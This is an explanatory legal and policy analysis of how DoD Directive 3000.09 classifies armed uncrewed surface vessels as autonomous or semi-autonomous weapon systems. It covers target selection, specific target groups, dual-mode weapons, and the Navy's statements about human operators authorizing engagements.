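# How DoD Directive 3000.09 Applies to Armed Uncrewed Surface Vessels

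## The directive and the armed vessels it covers

DoD Directive 3000.09 is the United States military's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. It governs how the armed forces design, buy, test and use weapons in which software does some or all of the finding and attacking of targets. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and has no separate rules for ships.

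The Navy has been developing uncrewed surface vessels, which are ships and boats that can operate with nobody aboard, under remote control or the control of their own software. It wants some of them to carry missiles. The directive has two main categories for such a vessel. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can pick its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The category matters because many autonomous weapon systems need the approval of three top Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding (operational use, as opposed to tests and experiments), while purely semi-autonomous ones do not. Having no crew does not by itself make a vessel an autonomous weapon system, since a person ashore may control every shot, and crewed ships can also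 carry weapons that select their own targets.

### What kind of rule a directive is

A DoD directive is an internal order. The Department of War's *Processing DoW Issuances* (2025), a guide for the staff who draft such documents, classes directives as formal "issuances", along with instructions, manuals and directive-type memorandums. Directive 3000.09 binds the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the military departments (including the Department of the Navy), the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and every other part of the department. It is neither a statute nor a treaty, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior approvals it requires in cases of urgent military need.

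Directive 3000.09 is still much firmer than advice. It is a formal issuance that assigns duties to named offices. The Secretary of the Navy, for example, must submit any weapon that needs senior approval, and commanders in the field must use each weapon in line with its approval. By contrast, Alissa Czyz described the Pentagon's 2021 memo on responsible AI as "not a department instruction" but something the department had signaled that its staff should implement. Czyz directed a review by the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog that works for Congress, which is covered in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

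American forces must also follow the law of war, whatever the directive provides, and the directive requires lawyers to check that each weapon complies with that law. Congress has added reporting duties, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes. The Secretary of Defense must notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, report to them every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of waivers. These statutes do not turn the directive's contents into law.

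Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who briefed reporters on the 2023 version of the directive, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. He added that it does not cover science and technology work, meaning early research. This exclusion matters for ships because the Navy's uncrewed vessels began as research projects.

Since an executive order of September 5, 2025, the Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary title, and the Secretary of Defense has also been called the Secretary of War. Directives that carry the older name have the same force as before.

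### Which text is in force

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on November 21, 2012. It was set to expire after ten years unless the department reissued it, cancelled it or certified it as current. The department made an administrative change to the text on May 8, 2017. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved a full replacement, which took effect on January 25, 2023 and cancelled the original. Horowitz attributed the timing to a bureaucratic requirement that the department reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". Some of the changes are significant for uncrewed vessels, however. The 2023 text adds an exemption for defending such vessels and omits a 2012 sentence about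 lost communications.

Directive 3000.09 is due for another revision under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on artificial intelligence in national security, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026. Section 3(a) gives the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an update, a deadline that fell on September 3, 2026, and requires a review every year after that. The memorandum sets few requirements for the update's content. The update must "ensure the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and fit the memorandum's general policy, which favors faster adoption of AI while requiring systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A strict reading of that definition would bear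 on a ship that has lost its radio link, but section 3(a) does not mention ships, lost links or the directive's definitions.

No replacement had appeared publicly by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* treated the revision as still to come. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, written before the deadline, reported unease among congressional Democrats and a defense official's statement that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official was describing existing policy, in stricter terms than the directive's wording supports, and the statement does not indicate what a new text would contain.

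As far as the public record shows, the January 2023 text is in force. Section 3(a) does not suspend the existing directive, and nothing in the memorandum cancels it if the deadline passes. The department could have signed an update without releasing it, because the law requires it to notify committees but not to publish the update.

### The vessels

Two research efforts gave the Navy its first large uncrewed vessels. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, developed Sea Hunter, an unarmed trimaran meant to trail submarines. In May 2019 the Navy set up a squadron to work out how to use such vessels, initially with one Sea Hunter and a Zumwalt-class destroyer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2023). The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office ran the other effort, Overlord, which produced four test ships. The office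 put about $370 million into uncrewed vessels over three years, held a final demonstration in December 2021, and handed the ships and their control software to the Navy. One of the four, Ranger, had fired an SM-6 missile in a test earlier in 2021.

The Navy meant these prototypes to lead to two classes. Under plans the Congressional Research Service described in April 2023, the Large Unmanned Surface Vehicle would be 200 to 300 feet long and displace 1,000 to 2,000 tons, about the size of a corvette. It would mainly carry anti-ship and land-attack missiles, in a vertical launch system with 16 to 32 tubes. Despite its name, it might sometimes have carried a few crew members, particularly in its early years. The Navy planned to buy nine between fiscal years 2025 and 2028 for about $2.3 billion. The Medium Unmanned Surface Vehicle, at roughly 500 tons, would start with surveillance sensors and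 electronic warfare equipment.

Those plans are no longer current. The congressional defense committees had already doubted that the Navy was allowing enough time to develop the technology and operating concepts, and had made it restructure the large-vessel program. In 2025 the Navy moved to combine the two classes into a single program, the Modular Attack Surface Craft, built around payloads in shipping containers. The idea of an uncrewed vessel that carries missiles remains, but the tube counts and prices from 2023 no longer describe anything the Navy is buying.

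The Navy also wants smaller craft, including some that crewed warships would launch to extend their reach. A small boat can carry a gun or a few light missiles, or it can carry an explosive charge and be the weapon itself.

The Pentagon has shifted money and organization toward autonomous weapons generally. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Pentagon established the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million and requested roughly $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027. The group works across the services, so that sum does not measure spending on ships. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous weapons, NPR reported.

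Software already steers the Navy's larger prototypes, so CSIS goes too far when it argues that every uncrewed surface vessel still depends on a continuous link to a human operator to navigate, identify targets and fire. The claim is more plausible for targeting, which is the part that matters under the directive.

### Why arming a vessel brings it in

The directive does not cover unarmed vessels, however autonomous they are. The 2012 text excluded "unarmed, unmanned platforms". The Department of Defense's 2023 text excludes all unarmed platforms, whether operated remotely or by people on board, and whether autonomous or semi-autonomous. Directive 3000.09 therefore does not apply to an unarmed Sea Hunter that crosses the Pacific without human help. Unarmed platforms are excluded because the directive is meant to reduce the risk of unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people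 or things that commanders did not intend to target. Safety and navigation rules cover the risk that an unarmed ship will collide with another vessel.

An uncrewed surface vessel comes under the directive once it is armed. The 2023 text applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, and expressly includes remotely operated armed platforms. It uses the definition of "weapon system" in the department's dictionary, which has long covered a weapon together with the equipment and means of delivery it needs. That includes a vessel that carries missiles to their launch point. A covered vessel is not necessarily autonomous, so someone still has to determine which category it belongs to.

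The line between armed and unarmed vessels is less clear than it looks, partly because the directive's glossary does not define "unarmed". A ship that takes its payload in containers could carry radar equipment one month and missiles the next. The sensible reading is that the Navy must apply the directive before the missiles are aboard, because it covers design, development and testing as well as use. If a vessel's plans include launch tubes, the directive applies from the design stage, except to the early research that Horowitz described.

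Vessels used for electronic warfare are harder to classify. The directive covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and the 2012 text gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example. A medium vessel that only listens for radio signals is unarmed on any ordinary reading, but one that also jams an enemy's radar arguably applies force and so comes under the directive.

The 2023 text leaves unclear whether the directive covers an explosive boat that a sailor steers by video until impact. It excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser- and wire-guided weapons, but includes guided munitions "capable of automated target selection". The boat could be excluded because it resembles a wire-guided torpedo, or covered as an armed platform under remote operation. Once the boat's software can pick out a target, the manual-guidance exclusion no longer applies.

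An unarmed scout may find a target and pass it to an armed ship. The directive excludes the scout because it is unarmed, yet its software may have done most of the targeting. CSIS wants the update to close this kind of gap by defining an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets, including software that commands weapons from elsewhere. The current definition may already cover such software, since it depends on what a system can do and not on where its parts are. But the exclusion of unarmed platforms supports the opposite reading, and an explicit rule would be clearer.

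### From detection to impact

Classifying an armed vessel requires knowing which tasks its software does and which people do. The list below divides an attack into seven steps. Most of these functions also appear in the glossary of the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, in its description of what software may do in a semi-autonomous weapon system, but the seven-step division is not the directive's own.

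| Step | What happens | Position in a semi-autonomous system |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A radar, camera or radio receiver picks up an object | Software may do this |
| Track | Repeated detections give the object's course and speed | Software may do this |
| Identify | An operator or software works out what the object is, such as a tanker or a missile boat | Software may do this |
| Select | An operator singles out the object, or a specific group, as a target for engagement | An operator must keep this decision |
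| Authorize | A person with the authority to do so permits the attack | The glossary has no separate entry |
| Fire | The vessel launches the weapon | Software may choose the moment |
| Guide | The weapon travels to the target and homes in on it | Software may do this |

These steps need not all take place on one vessel. An aircraft might detect and track an enemy ship, an officer on a destroyer might select it and authorize the attack, and an uncrewed vessel a hundred miles away might do nothing except launch the missile.

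These steps can also happen in a different order. A commander can authorize attacks before any target has appeared. A missile that switches on its seeker late in flight may detect several ships, and something very like target selection then happens again after launch, with no operator watching.

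## How the directive separates autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by who selects the targets. Its two main definitions do not mention speed, range, lethality or artificial intelligence. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the Pentagon's news report on the reissued directive, Jim Garamone cites a defense official who similarly said that some autonomous weapons will contain no AI.

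Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, "once activated", it can choose and attack targets with no "further intervention by an operator". A weapon can therefore be autonomous even if people decide a great deal before activation, such as where it will go and what it will look for. The glossary does not define activation. For a vessel that leaves harbor weeks before a fight, it could mean the departure or the later order that enables the weapons. The later moment makes more sense, because if activation happened at departure, a single arming command in mid-voyage would count as "further intervention" and exclude almost any vessel from the category.

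An autonomous system must be able to both "select and engage" targets. Software that selects targets but has to wait for a person before firing does not meet this definition.

The operator must be human. The 2012 definitions of both categories referred to a "human operator". The 2023 versions drop the word "human", but the glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, annotated its replacement for CNAS, a Washington think tank. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) remarked of this definition that there is no need to worry about "bots controlling bots". A weapon that can select and engage targets without an operator's input is still autonomous even if an operator watches and can call off an attack.

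A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Despite the name, this definition does not require any autonomy. A gun that a sailor aims and fires by remote control meets it, since the gun engages only what the sailor chose.

### Capability and intent

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon "can" select and engage targets by itself, while a semi-autonomous weapon is "intended" to engage only targets that an operator has picked. A single weapon can meet both definitions because the first depends on capability and the second on intended use. For example, a vessel would meet both if its software could carry out a whole attack by itself but Navy procedures required an officer to pick every target.

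There are good reasons to classify a weapon either by its capability or by how it is used. Engineers can examine software to find out what it can do, whereas the Navy could change its procedures overnight without modifying the vessel. But a test based only on capability would cover many weapons that their users always keep under close control, and a small software change might be enough to change a weapon's classification.

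The directive's rules on approval depend largely on how a weapon is intended to be used. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review if they have no modes in which they "are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". The directive's flow chart has a similar test, which is whether a weapon is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system". On this wording, a capability that nobody plans to use probably does not trigger review. However, under the 2023 text, the Pentagon's acquisition chief must make sure that programs document why a weapon falls under an exemption, before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders in the field then need specific approval to use or modify the weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions.

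Noah Tan, writing for Just Security in July 2026, gives the example of Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can recognize and track targets and coordinate attacks with one another. Anduril has marketed them as supervised by an operator, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on whether to engage. Tan concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends on both its technical capacity to act alone and "the choice to let it do so", and takes the Pentagon's test to be whether a system is "able and authorized" to act alone. The word "authorized" is not in the directive's glossary definition, and Tan's reading fits the exemption from senior review better than it fits the glossary. A strict reader of the glossary could call the Altius autonomous and still find that it needs no senior review, provided the military intends to use it only with an operator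 selecting the targets.

Intent is also hard to establish from outside. According to a 2021 United Nations report, the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, may have been used in Libya against convoys and retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says an operator is meant to carry out the drone's strike missions. An outsider would face the same difficulty with an armed vessel, since its hull and launchers look the same under either set of procedures.

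### What a semi-autonomous weapon may do by itself

Software can do most of the work in a semi-autonomous weapon. Under the 2023 text, it can acquire, track and identify targets, time the shot and guide the weapon in (see the table above). It can also cue potential targets to operators (draw attention to them) and prioritize targets that an operator has already selected. The list is open-ended, but in every case the operator must retain control over "the decision to select individual targets and specific target groups". An operator could meet this condition by approving a contact that software had found, tracked, identified and flagged. The definition does not specify how long the operator must look at the contact or how much the operator must know about it. The separate requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment governs whether a quick approval is enough.

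Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia, shows how such a division of labor can work. By Tan's account, operators chose the final targets on their screens. The drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritize targets with onboard computer vision, and detonate on impact. If the drones prioritized only among targets their operators had chosen, these functions all fit the semi-autonomous category.

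Homing missiles are harder to classify because they may find their targets after launch. The glossary treats "fire and forget" and lock-on-after-launch munitions as semi-autonomous if their users follow certain tactics and procedures. These must "maximize the probability" that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its "acquisition basket" (the area it can search) are ones an operator has selected.

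This can be difficult at sea. A missile flying at 500 knots takes 12 minutes to cover 100 nautical miles, in which time a warship making 30 knots can move six. The crew must predict where the warship will be and allow for any tanker or ferry that could enter the seeker's acquisition basket. Under the directive, they should maximize the probability that only the selected target is in the basket, but there is no minimum probability they must reach. A missile that hits the wrong ship despite proper procedures is therefore still semi-autonomous, and the directive calls the result an unintended engagement.

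The exception applies only if an operator has selected a target. If a crew fires the same missile toward an empty stretch of sea, hoping it will find an enemy there, the procedures have no selected target to isolate, so that use looks autonomous.

### Target selection in 2012 and 2023

Both definitions depend on the term "selection." The department reworded its definition of that term in 2023 and made several related changes.

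| Point | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | The determination that a target "is to be engaged" | The identification of a target "for engagement" |
| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group, as opposed to a class or type |
| Operator | A person who operates a weapon system | A person who operates a platform or weapon system |
| Guided munitions covered | Those that can "independently select and discriminate targets" | Those "capable of automated target selection" |
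| Weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes | No express rule | Senior review, unless an exemption applies |

Determining that a ship is to be attacked involves a decision, while identifying a ship can mean just working out which one it is. Under the 2023 text, software may identify potential targets. The new wording could therefore matter in three ways.

The 2023 wording could put more weapons in the autonomous category. Suppose a commander orders an attack on any missile boat that enters a strait, and a vessel's software later finds one and fires. Under the Department of Defense's 2012 text, the Navy might have argued that the commander had made the determination in advance and the software had only recognized the boat. That argument was already weak, because the commander had not singled out a particular boat. It is weaker under the 2023 wording, because the software plainly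 identified the boat for engagement.

The new wording could also reduce what an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon has to do. If selecting a target means only identifying it, the operator might confirm that a contact is the enemy ship and let software decide whether to attack. But the glossary still requires operator control over "the decision to select", which suggests that selecting a target involves more than identifying it.

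If a program ranks several ships for attack and an operator approves the first on the list, the operator has clearly made the determination under the 2012 wording. The 2023 wording is better read as treating a ship as only a *potential* target until the operator picks it, since the glossary allows software to identify potential targets and cue them to operators. Someone could object that the program had already identified the ship "for engagement". On that reading, the weapon would fit neither category, because it could not engage without the operator but its targets would come from software.

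The department probably did not intend to change the boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in 2023. Horowitz described that year's changes as minor. Scharre, who set out to comment only on the most significant changes, did not discuss the new wording of "target selection". He found the core of the autonomous definition and the substance of the semi-autonomous one unchanged.

### Specific target groups

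The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a specific target group instead of picking each ship individually. The 2023 text defines this as a discrete group of potential targets, for example "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels". The definition does not include a general class of targets or a specific type, such as a particular model of aircraft.

An officer could select a flotilla of four ships that a patrol aircraft is following and let software divide the missiles among them. If the officer instead names only a type of target, such as any frigate of a certain class, the vessel's software chooses which frigates to attack, so the vessel is operating autonomously.

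The 2012 text used the phrase "specific target groups" without defining it, and Scharre recalls that this caused considerable confusion. The 2023 text defines the phrase. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the new text because it directly affects how much autonomy a semi-autonomous weapon may have.

Limiting an attack to an area on a chart does not obviously turn a type of target into a group of targets. "Any enemy frigate inside this box" still describes a type, with a limit on where the vessel may look for it. The directive separately requires weapons in both categories to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with their commanders' intentions. Scharre takes this to rule out autonomous weapons without limits in time and geography, but staying within such limits does not make a weapon semi-autonomous. The hard case is a box that, according to good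 intelligence, contains exactly four enemy frigates and no others. An order to attack frigates there would pick out a discrete group in practice, and the directive does not specify whether that is enough for the weapon to count as semi-autonomous.

A target group can also break up before the weapon reaches it. In Tan's hypothetical, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. Tan doubts that the original human decision still covers a search for individual tanks, and wants the Pentagon to explain how tightly bound a group must be.

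A flotilla that scatters among merchant ships poses the same problem. If sensors have tracked each warship continuously, the weapon is still attacking the group that the operator selected. If the sensors have lost the warships and the software searches again for ships that resemble them, the weapon is matching a type of target, and it becomes hard to justify calling it semi-autonomous.

### Weapons with two modes

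Operators can switch many weapons between levels of autonomy. Scharre gives the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air defense system as examples. The 2012 directive had no express rule for such weapons. The 2023 version expressly includes weapons with "both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation" among the autonomous weapons that need senior approval, unless an exemption applies. A weapon with both modes therefore counts as autonomous even if operators rarely use its autonomous mode.

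A weapon with an autonomous mode loses the review exemption for semi-autonomous systems, but that mode may qualify for a different exemption, as some defensive modes do. Scharre's summary, that such a weapon must go through review, is therefore slightly too broad.

Under the rule, an armed vessel is not purely semi-autonomous if the Navy plans a mode in which the vessel selects its own targets in an emergency. This holds even if officers select every target in normal operations and seldom use the emergency mode.

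The rule doesn't settle how to treat a dormant mode that nobody plans to use. A vessel's software might include code for autonomous attacks because the manufacturer sells the same software to other customers. If the Navy locks that code and writes no procedures for it, the vessel is arguably not "intended to function" in that mode. Training crews to unlock the code would be strong evidence that the vessel is intended to function that way.

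### Steering does not decide the category

Self-steering alone does not make a vessel an autonomous weapon system. Neither definition mentions navigation, and the directive excludes unarmed platforms, even autonomous ones. A ship could cross an ocean by itself and still be a semi-autonomous weapon system if an officer ashore selects every target. A boat that a sailor steers by remote control would carry an autonomous weapon if its gun selected its own targets. Steering is part of the attack only when the boat is itself the munition and steers into its target.

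The directive's terms for platforms are slightly confusing. Its purpose clause refers to "armed platforms that are remotely operated or operated by onboard personnel", and the glossary defines a remotely operated platform as one that an operator elsewhere "actively" controls. An armed vessel steering itself across the Pacific has nobody aboard and nobody actively controlling it, so it fits neither description. The 2012 text had no such gap because it referred to "manned and unmanned platforms" and defined an unmanned platform as one without its operator physically on board.

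The 2023 text covers self-steering armed vessels, and their omission from the purpose clause's list of platforms looks like loose drafting. The clause introduces that list with "including", so it need not be complete, and the applicability section covers all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. One exemption also expressly concerns the defense of "remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels", so the drafters clearly had autonomous vessels in mind. Scharre treats the purpose clause's new wording, in which "remotely operated" replaces "unmanned", as a slight change that makes clear the platforms must be armed.

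### Hull, launcher, missile or network

Both definitions begin with "a weapon system", and the classification can depend on how much of the equipment that phrase covers. The 2023 text relies on the department's dictionary to define the term. Under the 2012 text, platforms, munitions and sub-munitions could function either as semi-autonomous weapon systems or "as subcomponents" of them, so a missile could be a weapon system in its own right and also part of a larger one that included the vessel carrying it. The 2023 text omits this passage but still covers some guided munitions separately, so it also seems to allow one weapon system to be part of another.

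A missile on an uncrewed vessel may be an ordinary semi-autonomous homing weapon when classified by itself. But if the vessel has software that selects the missile's targets, the vessel and missile together form an autonomous system.

Suppose the vessel only receives coordinates and launches. If an officer on a destroyer chose the target, the arrangement is semi-autonomous, because the definition does not require the operator to be on the vessel. If software on the destroyer chose the target and no person intervened, the vessel alone fits neither definition. It is not autonomous because it cannot select targets, and it is not semi-autonomous because its targets come from software and an operator must be a person. The definitions give a sensible answer only if the destroyer's software counts as part of the weapon system, in which case the whole arrangement is autonomous.

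The 2023 text gives some support to this wider view. One of its exemptions covers "networked defense" in which the autonomous weapon is somewhere other than the installation it protects, so the drafters were considering dispersed equipment. But the directive has no rule for where a network stops being one weapon system, so a radar that feeds a hundred launchers could be part of one system or of a hundred.

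### The debate over the definitions

*Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an article from the Brazilian think tank CEBRI, notes that no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons existed and that the directive's 2012 wording was widely used in the international debate. Much of the criticism is therefore aimed at a general idea of autonomous weapons, and the directive is the best-known statement of that idea.

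One complaint is that the definition is too broad. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), Nathan Wood notes that the test of selecting and engaging targets covers ordinary, decades-old equipment. Wood's examples include the close-in guns that most navies use against incoming missiles, anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radar signals) and many loitering munitions, which circle while they wait for a target. Wood mainly objects to campaigners who define autonomous weapons this broadly and then argue as if none of them could tell soldiers from civilians.

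Wood is right that the close-in guns are autonomous weapons, which means crewed warships carried such weapons long before anyone proposed arming uncrewed ones. But the directive as a whole classes fewer weapons as autonomous than its one-sentence definition alone would. An anti-radiation missile that a pilot fires at a particular radar can be semi-autonomous under the rule for homing munitions. By contrast, Tan notes that Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and attack radar emitters by itself since the early 1990s, is arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition.

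A broad definition also does less harm in the directive than it would in a ban. A weapon that the directive classes as autonomous may still be lawful and useful, and the directive exempts many familiar defensive weapons from senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that dozens of countries were interested in a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and to regulate all others. If negotiators used the Pentagon's definition, they would have to separate close-in guns from the weapons they wanted to ban.

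Tan thinks the existing categories are serviceable and does not want a wholesale rewrite, but argues that the Pentagon should explain how they apply to current weapons and to new uses of AI. One such use is what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out multi-step tasks and propose courses of action to commanders. Tan expects autonomy to shift from individual weapons to networks of machines, which would make a definition written for a single weapon system harder to apply.

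Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS also accept that the directive's test is functional, but they want a bigger change. They complain that people still apply the test to the drone or munition that does the damage, even as software increasingly combines sensor data, assigns targets and works out what should strike them. They want this software treated as a weapon system in its own right, and envisage a common network in which an Army surveillance aircraft could cue a Navy loitering munition that was closer to the target.

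Bondar and Mande also cite the White House memorandum that ordered the update. The memorandum treats AI as a stack of technologies and requires AI systems themselves to be controllable. Bondar and Mande therefore argue that a definition that covers only the munition would leave out the layer where the lethal decision is made. This is a reasonable policy argument, but the memorandum does not prescribe a new definition.

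The CSIS proposal is strongest where software sends targets to a vessel and no person intervenes, because a narrow reading of "weapon system" gives the wrong answer in that case. It is weaker where CSIS says the directive should reach any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would cover a program that sorts reconnaissance photographs for an analyst, even if people made every later decision. The definition CSIS proposes is more careful, since it covers only agents that can select and engage targets unaided. A modest amendment stating that a weapon system includes any software that selects its targets, wherever that software runs, could achieve most of what CSIS wants.

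## What the Navy has said about who fires the weapons

An armed vessel's category depends partly on how the Navy intends to use it, and the main public evidence of that is what the Navy has told Congress and shipbuilders. Its clearest statement came in March 2023, when it told Congress that its planned large missile vessel would be unable to fire unless a person elsewhere took deliberate action. The Navy has since abandoned that vessel and has not repeated the promise in its main public statements about the successors.

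### In the loop and on the loop

Navy documents describe the operators of uncrewed vessels as "in the loop" or "on the loop". In discussions of weapons, a person in the loop usually has to approve an attack before it happens, while a person on the loop watches and can stop it. Used this way, "in the loop" fits the directive's category of semi-autonomous weapons fairly well, as "on the loop" does its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, whose operators can stop engagements before unacceptable damage occurs.

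The Navy has used the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently. It explained them in a June 4, 2019, email that the Congressional Research Service cited in a March 2021 report. According to the email, an operator is in the loop when there is "continuous or near-continuous observation and/or control" of the vessel. An operator is on the loop when the vessel controls its own actions much of the time and the operator may intervene occasionally, in response to a prompt or incoming data. Both explanations concern how closely an operator attends to the vessel, and neither mentions weapons.

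This makes the Navy's terms a poor guide to the directive's categories. Because the Navy's definition includes the words "and/or", a sailor who only watches on a screen while a vessel's software chooses a target and fires would still be in the loop. Under the directive, that vessel would be an autonomous weapon system. An operator on the loop might not be a supervisor in the directive's sense, since someone who checks only from time to time may be too late to prevent unacceptable damage.

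| Navy term | What it means for the vessel | Category if the weapons worked the same way |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | An operator observes or controls it almost continuously | Semi-autonomous if the operator selects the targets, supervised autonomous if the operator only watches and can intervene |
| On the loop | It mostly runs itself, and an operator may intervene | Semi-autonomous if it waits for an operator to select a target, otherwise autonomous, and supervised only if the operator can intervene in time |
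| Fully autonomous | It runs itself | Autonomous |

The term "semi-autonomous" causes the same confusion. In 2019 the Navy used it for a vessel with an operator on the loop, which did not specify who selects targets. Later budget documents describe the large and medium vessels as capable of semi-autonomous operation "with operators in-the-loop or on-the-loop". This describes how the ships are run, though a reader who knows the directive could easily take it as a reference to the directive's categories.

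### The first plans

Early on, the Navy wanted its large uncrewed vessels to be able to operate alone or alongside crewed warships, and with people in the loop, with people on the loop or "fully autonomously", according to a March 2021 Congressional Research Service report. The description of these modes included no separate rule for weapons.

In its long-range shipbuilding plan for fiscal year 2020, the Navy listed "the policy challenges associated with employing deadly force from autonomous vehicles" among the issues it had to understand thoroughly before uncrewed vessels could replace ships that count toward the size of the fleet. The Senate Armed Services Committee quoted this passage in June 2019 and raised its own concern about the legal status of armed vessels. It ordered the Navy to report by November 1, 2019 on the weapons each version would carry and on the "detect-to-engage sequence"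 for each weapon, the steps from first noticing a target to attacking it.

Congress then deferred the question by providing $50 million for fiscal year 2020 to design large vessels without vertical launch tubes for missiles. In its budget for the following year, the Navy left the tubes out of the specification but reserved space for other payloads.

### The 2021 Unmanned Campaign Framework

The Department of the Navy's *Unmanned Campaign Framework* (2021) is the Navy and Marine Corps' overall strategy for uncrewed systems. Its page on law, policy and ethics contains no rule that only people may release weapons. The document does not use the phrase "weapons release authority" or mention Directive 3000.09. Its closest reference to the directive is a general aim of remaining consistent with "DOD policy".

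The page uses the directive's main standard, making "the continued exercise of appropriate levels of human judgment" a central tenet for the use of uncrewed systems. But that standard applies to autonomous weapons as well as semi-autonomous ones, so it does not require a person to select every target or fire every shot.

Other sentences on the page point toward more autonomy. The Department of the Navy expected to delegate "some degree of autonomy" to uncrewed systems in the future so that they could "make determinations", and it expressly included weapon systems. It did not specify which determinations, so they could range from identifying a ship to choosing which one to attack. The page also includes a commitment to use "autonomous weapon systems" ethically and lawfully, which suggests the Navy had not ruled such weapons out.

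According to the same page, people remain responsible for complying with the law of armed conflict. This does not guarantee that a person will choose the targets, because a commander can be responsible for an attack by a weapon that chose its own target, just as a commander is responsible for a minefield.

The Framework seems to have been written before the Navy had settled the question. One of the tasks it sets is to "detail the degree to which an unmanned system may operate autonomously". It describes a range of control from human-operated to "near-independent autonomy", and its examples include a surface vessel carrying out an independent mission inside a set area. It describes autonomy as critical where communications are unreliable or where a system must adapt at machine speed. Both conditions are likely in a naval battle, and both make it harder to keep a person involved in each attack.

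Two days after the Framework came out, three senior Navy and Marine Corps officials testified to a House subcommittee. Their testimony, *Department of the Navy Unmanned Systems* (Stefany, Kilby and Smith, 2021), promised systems with the endurance and resilience "to operate with infrequent human interaction". The officials also expected machine learning to let uncrewed systems perform "at mission speeds beyond human capacity". Neither remark was specifically about weapons, and elsewhere the officials described autonomy as the key to navigating reliably for weeks or months. Still, infrequent interaction is hard to reconcile with the Navy's own definition of an operator in the loop, which requires almost continuous attention.

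### The 2023 promise

By March 2023 the Navy was far more specific. In its fiscal year 2024 budget, which the Congressional Research Service quoted that April, the Navy ruled out both "autonomous payload engagement" and "a complete detect-to-engage sequence" by the Large Unmanned Surface Vehicle. The payload includes the vessel's missiles. The vessel would be "incapable of payload activation, deactivation, or engagement" unless a "remote, off-hull human operator", on a crewed warship or at a station ashore, took deliberate action.

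The Navy also planned to leave out any components that would allow someone to fire from aboard the vessel. In April 2023, Rear Admiral Casey Moton, then in charge of the Navy's uncrewed vessel programs, said of the steering technology that "we're fairly close on the autonomy", but he expected the vessel to need a small crew for critical moments in maneuvering. Under the budget's terms, that crew could not have launched a missile.

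The promise also covered prototypes carrying payloads that were not part of the vessel's own equipment, so it seems to have applied to later missile tests on the Overlord ships as well as to the finished class.

The Navy's promise was stricter than the directive in some respects. The directive allows autonomous weapons if they pass senior review or qualify for an exemption, but the Navy ruled out any autonomous engagement by this vessel. The promise also covered what the vessel could do, not only how the Navy meant to use it, so the vessel would have had no autonomous engagement mode that could be switched on later.

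The Navy's budget wording was looser than the directive in another respect. The directive requires the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon to control the decision to select targets, while the Navy promised only a deliberate action before an engagement, which an operator could take against a ship that software had picked out. In most cases, a person who looks at a contact and deliberately fires at it has also selected it, and so meets both requirements. An operator who approved a long list of software-generated targets with a single command might meet only the Navy's, and the budget wording does not exclude that. It also does not specify what a missile's own seeker may do after launch, which depends on the rules for homing weapons.

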